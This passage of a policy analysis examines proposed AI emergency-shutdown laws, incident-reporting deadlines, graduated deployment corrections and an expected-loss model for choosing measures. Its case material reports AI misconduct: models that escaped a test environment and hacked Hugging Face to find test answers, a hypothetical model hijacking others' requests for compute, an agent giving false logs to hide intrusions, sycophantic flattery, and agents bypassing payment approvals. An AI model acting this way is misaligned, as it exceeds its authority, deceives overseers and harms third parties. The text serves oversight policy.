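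The word "imminent" limits the bill less than it seems to, because the definition requires the risk to be imminent, but not necessarily the harm. Suppose a hosted model could help a small group develop a dangerous pathogen, but the group would need two years to do it. The risk is already present because the model can give the help now, even though there may be plenty of time for an ordinary lawsuit or a new regulation before any harm occurs. The workplace test would not treat this as an imminent danger, but a literal reading of the bill would. That reading makes almost every catastrophic risk imminent, because any existing risk is a present one. "Impending" extends the definition to risks that do not exist yet.

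A court might read the definition more narrowly, because the section is about emergency orders and judges dislike readings that make a word redundant. But another clause supports the broader reading. It lets the secretary skip advance notice to the developer if the "imminence of the catastrophic risk" leaves no time for it. If every order already required a danger that could not wait, the secretary would seldom need to decide separately whether there was time for notice.

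There is a reasonable case for the broad wording, because the last chance to stop an open-weight model can come years before anyone misuses it. A trigger that required the harm itself to be close would miss that chance. The workplace test would solve this problem, without turning every long-term risk into an emergency, if it measured the time left to prevent the harm. The secretary would have to find that the chance to prevent the catastrophe would probably pass before ordinary procedures could finish.

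Newer proposals are vaguer. The outline of the SAFE AI Act refers to a "serious and immediate danger", and California's governor recommended in November 2026 that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that both standards depend on judgment and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet them. A numerical threshold such as the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties helps only partly, because an official must still predict whether a model will cause that many.

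### Evidence, and when it arrives

Monitoring data from the developer's servers is usually the earliest evidence. It can reveal strange activity within minutes, but an alert rarely comes with an explanation, and officials outside the company do not normally see the data.

Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, may reveal a danger before release, but they are better evidence of a risk than of its timing. A test showing that a model can break into a bank's computer systems does not show that anyone is about to use it that way.

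An incident report is evidence of a real event, but it arrives afterward, and the company with the most to lose often writes it. An outside auditor has less reason to play the event down but can judge only what the company lets it see. The July FRONTIER Act tries to address this by giving licensed verifiers a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff at the largest developers.

The deadlines for passing this evidence on differ widely.

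| Law or bill | What must be reported | By whom, to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model | Frontier developer to the Commerce Department | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it occurred |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer to law enforcement | 24 hours after discovery |
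| FRONTIER Act, July text | Inadequate safeguards that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier to the secretary of commerce | 72 hours after the verifier's determination |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New information that undermines an earlier assessment | Verifier to the Commerce Department and the developer | 7 days after the verifier's determination |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident | Company to the secretary of homeland security | 15 days after becoming aware |
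| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer to state authorities, or to another appropriate authority if life is at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |

A fifteen-day reporting deadline is poorly suited to an emergency power, because a secretary of homeland security who relied on these reports would often learn of an incident after the damage was done. The bill lets the secretary investigate and subpoena documents, but someone must first give the secretary a reason to use those powers.

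The FRONTIER Act's deadlines are shorter, but the time starts running when a developer has a reasonable belief or a verifier has reached a conclusion. If a company has not yet looked into an alert, there may be no such belief or conclusion. The fastest report is due within 24 hours and goes to a law enforcement agency, but the secretary of commerce has the power to stop the model. The bill doesn't require the agency to pass the report on, so the secretary might hear of the danger two days later.

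Employees could sometimes close these gaps. The July text would let members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents confidentially. The under secretary for AI security would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. However, the text does not protect whistleblowers, and an engineer who saw a manager dismiss an alert may have the best evidence but also risk the most by sharing it.

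Some of this may improve soon. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Bureau of AI reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would broaden incident reporting, guarantee embedded access for verifiers and add civil penalties for near misses. Near misses are especially useful for judging imminence because they can show a danger developing while there is still time to stop it.

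### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately turned down some of their usual safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The models apparently targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team also discovered the activity.

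One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company's later technical report identified the prototype as the main driver of the intrusion. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

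On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Harm to outsiders was probably imminent by the time of the June alert. OpenAI could have ended the evaluation at once, but no public authority could have acted in time, since none is known to have heard about the alert. It is harder to say whether the staff decided unreasonably, because that depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and the published accounts do not give that number.

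Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Representative Lieu cited the incident as a reason to pass the Kill Switch Act. But his bill might not have covered it. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's statement, and excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. The secretary has the better argument, but the outcome is uncertain because the bill does not define "other structured testing".

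Even without the exclusion, the secretary would have had to fit the facts into one of the four categories. No report mentions deaths or anything close to $100 million in damage. Loss of control is the closest fit, but it requires the system to pursue an unintended goal, and these models were pursuing their assigned goal by means nobody intended. A further problem is that the bill applies to a company that makes the technology in question available to third parties, and OpenAI kept the prototype to itself.

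The FRONTIER Act's trigger fits this kind of conduct much better. It covers internal use and has no general exception for tests, and its list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the secretary of commerce would have needed to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The known damage alone would not have supported that finding, but it was possible because models that can break into one company's live systems might do the same to a hospital network. By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated the prototype and cut off its researchers' access to it, so any danger from that model would have been hard to call imminent.

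The reporting rules would have made a difference if the June alert had counted as a reportable incident under both bills and OpenAI had immediately recognized it as one. The FRONTIER Act would then have required a report by 30 June, and the Kill Switch Act by 12 July. But the staff who let the evaluation continue might well have concluded that there was nothing to report.

The exclusion for testing matters beyond this case. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, was pushing in August to add language on containing models.

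### An invented case: payments that nobody approved

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A large AI company hosts an agent that 40,000 businesses use to read invoices, keep their accounts, and pay suppliers and staff. Someone at each business must approve every payment above $10,000. On Sunday night the company installs an update. By 9 a.m. on Monday, twelve businesses have complained about large payments that nobody approved, and the company's logs contain thousands more with no approval on record.

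Two explanations fit these facts. The agent may have started sending payments without waiting for approval. Or people may have approved the payments as usual, and the update may have broken the log that records their approvals. If so, the twelve complaints could come from businesses where one employee did not know what another had approved, and an emergency order would be a false alarm. Bank records would confirm that the money moved but not whether anyone approved it.

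The table compares losses of $100 million and $1 billion a day, counted from the first bad payment. It assumes for now that the fault is real, all the money is lost, and the company and its model are large enough for both bills to apply. The last two rows also assume that the company recognizes a reportable incident immediately and reports it at the deadline.

| | $100 million a day | $1 billion a day |
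|---|---|---|
| Losses reach $100 million (Kill Switch Act) | After 24 hours | After 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Losses reach $1 billion (FRONTIER Act requires more) | After 10 days | After 24 hours |
| Losses when the FRONTIER Act report is due | $300 million | $3 billion |
| Losses when the Kill Switch Act report is due | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |

The harm is imminent at either rate under the workplace test's timing requirement, because it is already happening. The workplace act would not apply, though, since it covers only death and physical harm. The rate matters under the two bills because their triggers also depend on the size of the loss.

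Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could act on the basis of damage after one day at the lower rate and within hours at the higher one. The secretary could act even sooner if the agent rewrote the approval rule in pursuit of its own goal, because that is a loss-of-control scenario from the start, whatever the losses. If the update contains a bug that skips the approval step, the agent is not pursuing a new goal, and the secretary has to wait until the damage reaches $100 million.

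The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary of commerce act before losses reach $1 billion, but the secretary must find a material risk that a single incident will cost more than that. At $100 million a day, the fault would have to continue for more than ten days. That is hard to believe unless the company refuses to act and most of its customers fail to notice, because the company can turn off payments within minutes and the businesses can disconnect the agent themselves. At $1 billion a day, losses would exceed the threshold if the company spent Monday investigating and left the payments running until Tuesday.

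The losses must also come from a kind of conduct listed in the FRONTIER Act. An agent that deliberately gets around its users' approval is arguably evading their control. A bug that pays genuine suppliers twice is probably neither evasion nor theft, because theft normally requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. A simple bug that loses $1 billion a day could therefore meet the Kill Switch Act's trigger within hours without ever meeting the FRONTIER Act's.

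Recovered money also changes the timing, and on Monday morning nobody knows how much the banks will recover. If they recover 60 percent of the payments and only the rest counts as a loss, losses at the lower rate reach $100 million in two and a half days and $1 billion in 25 days. At the higher rate, they reach those amounts in six hours and two and a half days.

Nobody yet knows whether the fault is real, either. The Kill Switch Act requires a determination that an incident has occurred and does not provide for a preliminary one, so the secretary of homeland security would have to resolve the doubt or wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could issue a short-lived order on a "preliminary determination" of the risk, although that phrase does not settle how likely the danger must be. Calling the twelve businesses to ask who approved the payments might take an hour. If the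 fault is real, that hour would cost about $4 million at the lower rate and $42 million at the higher one.

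## Choosing the least restrictive measure that would work

The company in the payments case has many options short of switching off its agent. It could suspend service to the businesses that complained, disable payments, cap their size or go back to the agent's previous version. All of these leave more of the service running than a shutdown would, but each stops only some kinds of harm.

### How the graduated approach reached Congress

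The AI Kill Switch Act seems to take its basic idea from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper published in September 2023 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Deployment corrections* argued that testing before release would miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. Developers would therefore need ways to restrict models already in use, which the paper called deployment corrections.

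They borrowed the procedure from cybersecurity, where teams contain an intrusion before they fix its cause. They argued that a shutdown breaks customers' products and may send those customers to competitors, so a company with no other option will hesitate. If it can also filter some outputs or slow some users, it can act earlier and on weaker evidence.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list and described it as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine. In July 2026, the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" appeared in the heading of the Kill Switch Act's main section. The bill's measures closely match the paper's.

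| *Deployment corrections*, 2023 | AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restrict particular users | Suspend a risky account or user |
| Limit how often people use the model | Throttle its speed, user access or computing power |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Restrict certain uses | Suspend a risky pattern of use (the closest equivalent) |
| Shut the model down | Suspend it or shut it down |
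| Agree on backup systems in advance | Move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version |

The U.S. House of Representatives bill, though, would require companies to be able to suspend accounts and shut the system down, while the secretary of homeland security would only have to consider requiring more selective measures, such as the ability to disable a single capability. An emergency order could probably still demand one of these selective measures, because the bill's list of possible orders is open-ended, but the company might not have built the tools to carry it out.

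### Restricting accounts, functions and volume

Suspending an account works when the danger comes from one customer, such as someone using a model to write malware. An engineer can do it in minutes and reverse it just as fast. Suspension fails if the customer opens another account, or if the fault is in the model and any account can trigger it. It can also affect more people than intended. When a thousand people use a model through another company's app, the developer may see only the app, and suspending the app's account cuts off all of them.

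An agent may also hold credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that keep working after its account closes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Blocking works only for credentials that somebody knows about.

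If the harm always depends on one function, disabling that function stops it for every customer at once. If engineers built the function with its own switch, disabling or restoring it takes minutes. Customers lose whatever work relied on the function. The measure fails when the system has another way to get the same result. An agent that can no longer use its payment tool might still log in and send money through a bank's website if it can browse the web.

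Developers can also filter what a model produces, blocking text that looks like malware or the genome of a virus and letting everything else through. But some users get around filters by prompt injection, which means writing inputs that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Retraining the model to refuse dangerous requests takes longer, and O'Brien and colleagues note that it steers the model away from an ability without removing it. Even a restriction that looks mild can cause failures. If a developer reduces the amount of text a model can read at once, every request longer than the new limit fails.

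Slowing or capping use reduces the harm done per hour. A cap that cuts traffic by 90 percent would reduce 1,000 fraudulent emails an hour to about 100, but it would also delay honest users' emails. These limits suit harms that depend on volume, such as disinformation campaigns, and they give investigators time to work. They are nearly useless when a single answer, such as a design for a pathogen, is enough to cause a disaster.

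O'Brien and colleagues illustrate a cap with a hypothetical company that raises its limit on how many requests customers can send each hour. Users build autonomous agents that depend on the higher limit, and some of these agents attack a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It keeps the old limit in place for several months while it identifies the attackers.

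Limiting access to vetted users is more restrictive, because everyone else loses the service. It stops unvetted people from misusing a model, and it works within minutes if the developer already has a list of approved users. Without one, checking applicants could take weeks. It does not help if the model misbehaves in ordinary, honest use or if attackers can take over approved accounts. In another invented case in the paper, a company considers limiting its model to approved customers but expects hackers to break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

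### Going back to an earlier version

A rollback is often the best answer to a faulty update, because customers keep a working product. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI began releasing an update on 24 April and finished the next day. It later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the update endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

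By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back first, and chief executive Sam Altman said on 29 April that paying users would have it later that day.

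Rolling back the update was probably close to the least restrictive measure that would have worked. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, and users lost little more than the update's improvements, such as fresher data. The new system prompt was milder but removed only part of the problem. OpenAI could also have delayed the release, with almost no effect on the public, when some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. It went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it.

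A rollback removes only what the update introduced. Experts told Fortune (2025) that models telling people what they want to hear was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. The earlier version may have the same fault or an old security hole, or customers may have rebuilt their software around the new version. If an agent is sending out money, 24 hours is a long time, and the company needs a faster measure to limit the harm until the rollback is complete.

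### Suspending or shutting down a model

Suspending a model stops it from answering anyone but keeps it ready to restart. A provider can do this within minutes, and it stops every harm that passes through the provider's servers, including harms that nobody understands yet. When engineers cannot tell which function or customer is causing the harm, suspension may be the only measure they can trust.

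O'Brien and colleagues describe a night when, at 1 a.m., about 15 percent of a model's answers become unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users, but those users still receive nonsense. By 5 a.m. the security team concludes that somebody has hacked the system. The head of the team shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the cause is unknown and the company's written plan allows it. The team later discovers that the model itself was hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. The company then keeps its earlier models offline too, until it knows whether they might do the same.

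A full shutdown can go further than a suspension. The provider may cut power to the servers, destroy the model, or withdraw every version with no plan to restart. Destroying the model is irreversible and could erase evidence of what went wrong. The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did).

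Withdrawing a model used to cause fairly little disruption. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be more hesitant to withdraw models that were part of many other services. The provider can usually restart a suspended model within hours, but it can't bring back customers who have switched to a competitor or recover the work customers couldn't do during the suspension.

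### Halting internal use or training

Withdrawing a product does not stop the developer's own staff from using the model. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the prototype that did most of the damage had no public users. Halting internal use may therefore be the only effective measure. It can also burden the public less than disabling a popular feature would, because it mainly affects the company's researchers and schedule.

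*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference (running a trained model) and post-training (refining it further). If a dangerous model already exists, stopping the training of its successor doesn't remove the danger. Halting training makes sense when the concern is what the model would learn next, such as how to break into computers.

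Engineers can stop a training run within minutes. If they have saved its state, they can resume later, so the main losses are time and the use of the chips during the halt. The halt fails if another team has a copy of the model and continues training it. None of the measures listed in the Kill Switch Act mentions training, whereas the July text of the FRONTIER Act expressly allows the secretary of commerce to suspend development and internal use.

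### Copies that the developer cannot reach

Nearly all of these measures require the developer to control the model. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework because most of the restrictions would be unenforceable on published copies.

Apart from ending downloads, the remaining measures restrict services that the model or its users rely on. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model. This would affect many commercial users, since most AI deployments, especially the large ones, run on these companies' machines, but it would not stop someone with enough hardware of their own. Barnett and colleagues also suggest stricter identity checks for services that a runaway AI system might buy, such as computing power and banking. Those checks would inconvenience many people who have never used the model.

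The Kill Switch Act would help little with open-weight models. It covers companies that offer an AI system through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. It may therefore not cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, though it could cover a large cloud company that sells access to the same model. Officials were considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to an August 2026 article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

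Closed models can also end up outside their developers' control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the break-ins.

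Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses from narrowest to broadest. Once someone detects the problem, the options are to revoke the agent's credentials, shut down the model, close the data center, cut its network connections or cut its electricity. The broader measures affect more people who have nothing to do with the agent, and may still fail. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough today, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

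A provider that manages all copies of a hosted model from one control system can change or stop every one, even if thousands are running in many data centers. This may take hours. A stray copy is harder to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can be done in many small, inconspicuous places. If an agent can copy itself to new machines faster than anyone can find it, shutting down one site achieves little.

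Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes between containing and neutralizing the threat from an AI system that nobody controls any longer. Officials who cannot find every copy may still be able to slow the spread, so containment can be worth ordering even when stopping the system completely is impossible.

### Preparing to stop safely

A narrow measure is available in an emergency only if someone built and tested it beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a written plan that names who decides what, and regular training for likely incidents and especially dangerous ones. They also cite the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line trigger a pause. China's standards committee TC260 issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

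Some failures happen too fast for people to meet and decide what to do. In 2012 a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it $440 million in less than an hour. Automatic switches can react in time, but they also react to false alarms, and staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore all alarms. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown.

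Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has required on-call staff to pause any activity that triggers a monitoring alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, Axios reports. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Pausing by default makes sense when a pause disrupts little, as is usually the case in an internal test, but it would be much harder to defend if each pause cut off thousands of businesses.

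An automatic stop also depends on the monitor detecting a problem. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time. A company therefore still needs a way for people to trigger a stop by hand when no alarm has gone off.

The side effects of shutting down a model can be more dangerous than the fault that prompted it. If a provider shuts down a model because of a problem with payments, a hospital that uses the same model to check drug doses may suddenly have to do hundreds of checks by hand. To prevent this, the provider needs to know which services depend on its model, including those that use it through another company's software. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to sort customers in advance and contact the safety-critical ones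 first.

The Kill Switch Act deals with this only in part. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that receives an order would have to notify users as soon as practicable, but not necessarily before the system stops, so a hospital could learn of the order only when its software stops working.

Backups reduce the harm caused by shutting down an AI system. A hospital might switch to an earlier model, to conventional software or to people. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns businesses that a government shutdown could interrupt their work unless they can switch at once to another model. McEachran's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) also advises them to have a plan. A second product offers little protection if it runs on the same model,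 because both will stop together. Staff can serve as a backup only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work.

TechTarget advises technology managers to consider intervention capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires them. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require backup systems for critical uses. They also want exceptions to guarantees of continuous service, so that providers aren't under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

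Some critics oppose mandatory switches altogether. The strongest form of their objection is the title of a July 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. A switch that can stop a widely used model everywhere would be an attractive target, since anyone who gained control of it could cut off all the model's users at once. This risk is a good reason to protect the switch and require two people to approve the broadest measures, but a weaker reason to have no switch, because the provider's engineers can usually turn off a hosted model anyway.

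### A procedure for choosing

Someone who has to act within the hour cannot study every possible measure in depth. A short procedure helps:

1. Name the path to harm: what the system does, through which function, and whom it hurts.
2. Discard the measures that would not cut this path well enough.
3. Rank the remaining measures by how much they burden lawful use and development.
4. Check that someone can carry out the least burdensome one in time. If nobody can, move to the next.

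The most effective way to keep a measure narrow is to identify how the AI system would cause harm. If officials know only that "the AI is dangerous", nothing short of a shutdown is sure to work, but if they know that the danger lies in one function, they can restrict that function and leave the rest of the system running.

The second step uses the threshold from the necessity test. A combination of measures can meet that threshold even if no single measure does. For example, disabling an agent's payment tool and revoking its bank passwords may together stop payments that neither measure would stop alone.

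Whoever chooses between measures should compare their burdens by asking what people use the system for, whether they have a backup, and whether they can make up the loss later. The number of customers affected is a poor way to rank burdens, because cutting off ten thousand people from a writing assistant for a day may do less harm than cutting off one hospital from the system it uses to check drug doses.

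An order that looks narrow can turn out to be very broad if nobody checks whether the company can carry it out. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the company could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a global shutdown. The department could have learned this beforehand by asking the company's engineers.

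### Which measure fits the unapproved payments?

In the invented case, the suspected path to harm has three steps. The agent decides to pay, its payment tool sends an instruction to a bank, and the money leaves the customer's account. The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Would it stop the unapproved payments? | What would the businesses lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the twelve businesses that complained | No, the logs suggest that many others may be affected | The agent, at twelve businesses |
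| Block payments above $10,000 | Perhaps, unless the agent splits them into smaller ones | Large automatic payments |
| Limit the agent to vetted businesses | No, the suspected fault arises in ordinary use | The agent, at all other businesses |
| Disable the payment tool | Yes, if the agent has no other way to pay | All automatic payments, including wages |
| Restore the version from before Sunday | Yes, if the update is to blame, but perhaps only after hours | The update's improvements |
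| Shut down the agent | Yes, for payments not yet sent | Payments, invoice reading and bookkeeping |
| Halt internal use or training | No, customers would still be using the agent | Nothing |

Blocking only the large payments would let wages and small bills go out, but it might not stop the harm. The approval rule does not apply to small payments, so the company cannot tell from the missing approvals whether the small ones are correct. An agent that has found a way around one limit might also split a large payment into several small ones. The company could reconsider this option once its engineers know more.

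That leaves disabling the payment tool, rolling back the update and shutting the system down. The rollback might burden customers least, but on Monday morning nobody knows how long it would take or whether the update is the cause. The company can disable the payment tool now while it prepares the rollback, much as OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before it restored the old version.

A shutdown would also stop the agent from reading invoices and keeping accounts, which don't move any money. It could even make things worse, because businesses that have to pay their staff and suppliers by hand need to know whom they owe and how much. If the company disables only the payment tool, the agent can still tell them. Neither measure recalls payments that have already reached a bank, so the company has to contact the banks in either case.

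Disabling the payment tool is the least restrictive measure that would work if the company's engineers can do it within minutes and find no other way for the agent to pay. The company has to block payment instructions on its own servers, just before they go to the banks, and revoke any bank passwords the agent holds. Telling the agent to stop making payments would not be enough, since it may already be ignoring an instruction to wait for approval. If the engineers can't rule out another route, or if the banks still receive instructions afterward, the company should suspend the whole agent.

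## Weighing a measure when the facts are uncertain

Disabling the payment tool is the least restrictive effective measure only if the agent has no other way to pay. On Monday morning the engineers may be unsure of that, and nobody yet knows whether the fault is real, but someone still has to decide what to do. A restriction costs the businesses money even if the alarm is false, while waiting may cost them far more if the fault is real. Roughly estimating both costs makes it easier to see which unknowns matter.

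### A model of expected loss

Let p now stand for the probability that the danger is real, and H for the harm it would do each day if nobody intervened. A measure stops a share e of that harm and costs c a day in lost service, whether or not the danger is real. (In the test for imminence, p and c stood for lengths of time.) The expected daily loss is

L = pH(1 − e) + c.

The first term is the harm that gets past the measure, scaled down by the chance that there is any harm at all. Doing nothing stops nothing and costs nothing, so its expected loss is pH. A measure therefore beats inaction when pH(1 − e) + c < pH, which simplifies to

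p > c/(eH).

Now compare a narrow measure, with values e₁ and c₁, and a broad one, with e₂ and c₂. The broad measure stops more and costs more. It has the lower expected loss when

p > (c₂ − c₁) / (H(e₂ − e₁)).

The top of this fraction is the extra cost of the broad measure, and the bottom is the extra harm it would stop each day if the danger is real. An official who defends a shutdown by pointing to all the harm it would prevent is comparing it with doing nothing. If a narrower measure is available, the only harm that counts is the harm the shutdown would prevent and the narrower measure would not.

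### The payments case in numbers

In this invented example, disabling payments costs the businesses $1 million a day and stops 70 percent of the harm, allowing for the chance that the agent has another way to pay. Shutting down the agent costs $20 million a day and stops 99 percent of the harm. The fault has a 20 percent chance of being real.

| | Harm of 100 a day | Harm of 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
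| Expected daily loss if nobody acts | 20 | 200 |
| Expected daily loss with payments disabled | 7 | 61 |
| Expected daily loss with the agent shut down | 20.2 | 22 |
| Disabling payments beats doing nothing if p is above | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| A shutdown beats disabling payments if p is above | 66% | 6.6% |

At the lower rate of harm, disabling payments is clearly best, and a shutdown is slightly worse than doing nothing. At the higher rate, a shutdown is best by a wide margin, even though the evidence that the fault is real is no stronger. Finding out how much money is leaving the accounts may therefore be more urgent than finding out why. The company can quickly get an upper limit on the amount by adding up all payments with no recorded approval.

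Better engineering can also change which measure is best. At the higher rate, disabling payments would have the same expected loss as the shutdown if it stopped about 90 percent of the harm. If the engineers could raise that share from 70 to 95 percent by revoking the agent's bank passwords, the expected loss would fall to 11 a day, half that of a shutdown.

People who agree on everything except p can still want different measures. If the company puts the chance of a real fault at 5 percent, it should prefer to disable payments even at the higher rate, while an official who puts it at 20 percent should prefer the shutdown. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model of this disagreement, in which developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. In the model, a tax on expected harm does not solve the problem because the regulator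 cannot observe each developer's beliefs. The regulator does better by deciding directly whether the product may be released, first to a few users and then to everyone.

### What a time limit is worth

At the higher rate, a 30-day shutdown has an expected loss of 30 × 22 = 660. If the official instead orders a two-day shutdown and investigators settle the facts in that time, the expected loss over those two days is 44. There is an 80 percent chance that the alarm was false, in which case the agent restarts and the losses end. If the fault is real, which has a 20 percent chance, the best response is to continue the shutdown, which loses 30 a day, or 840 over the remaining 28 days. The expected total loss is 44 + 0.2 × 840 = 212.

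The whole saving of 448 comes from not keeping a harmless agent switched off for four more weeks, so a deadline saves nothing unless somebody investigates before it arrives. If there is only an even chance of settling the facts in the two days, and the official otherwise renews the shutdown for the rest of the month, the expected total is 436. If there is no chance of settling them in that time, the total is 660 again.

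A wrong finding can be worse than no finding. Suppose the investigators always recognize a false alarm but miss a real fault one time in ten. If the official then lifts every restriction and nobody notices the bad payments for the rest of the month, the expected total rises to 755, which is higher than the total for the month-long shutdown.

The official can avoid most of this loss by lifting the restrictions in stages. After a clean result from these investigators, the chance of a real fault is still about 2.4 percent. That is too low to justify a shutdown at the higher rate of harm, but well above the 0.14 percent at which disabling payments becomes worthwhile. Restarting the agent with payments still disabled reduces the total to about 386. If monitoring would catch an overlooked fault within a day, the official can restart everything, for a total of about 231.

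### Unreliable estimates and a system that adapts

Officials seldom have a single reliable value for p, but they may only need to know whether it is above the threshold. At the higher rate of harm, the threshold is 6.6 percent, so an estimate that p is between 2 and 20 percent doesn't settle the choice. Officials could then choose the measure that avoids the larger possible mistake. Shutting down the agent loses about 13 a day more than disabling payments if p is really 2 percent, while disabling payments loses 39 a day more than a shutdown if p is really 20 percent. This comparison favors the shutdown until someone can narrow the range.

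Uncertainty about the size of the harm works differently, because the model uses the average harm. If daily harm is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000, the average is 550, and a shutdown becomes the better choice above about 12 percent. An official who plans for 100 will do too little, and one who plans only for 1,000 will sometimes do too much.

The estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is may also be connected. If the logs show no approval for any large payment since Sunday, the apparent harm is enormous, but it is also more likely that the log is broken. Someone who multiplies the worst-case harm by a probability they estimated before looking at the logs would then exaggerate the danger.

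A measure usually does more damage the longer it lasts. Most businesses can put off paying a supplier for a day, but many cannot put off paying their staff for a month. Treating c as constant therefore understates the damage from a long shutdown.

The share of harm that a measure stops can also fall, because an agent may find a way around it. Suppose the agent reacts to the payment block by opening a bank's website and paying there. This makes the block less effective, and it also gives the official new evidence about the agent, since a broken log would not explain the behavior. If that evidence raises p to 90 percent and the block now stops only half of a daily harm of 100, the expected loss is 46 a day with payments disabled and about 21 with a shutdown. The shutdown is now the better measure, although the payment block was right on Monday morning.

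### Waiting, learning and harm that nobody can undo

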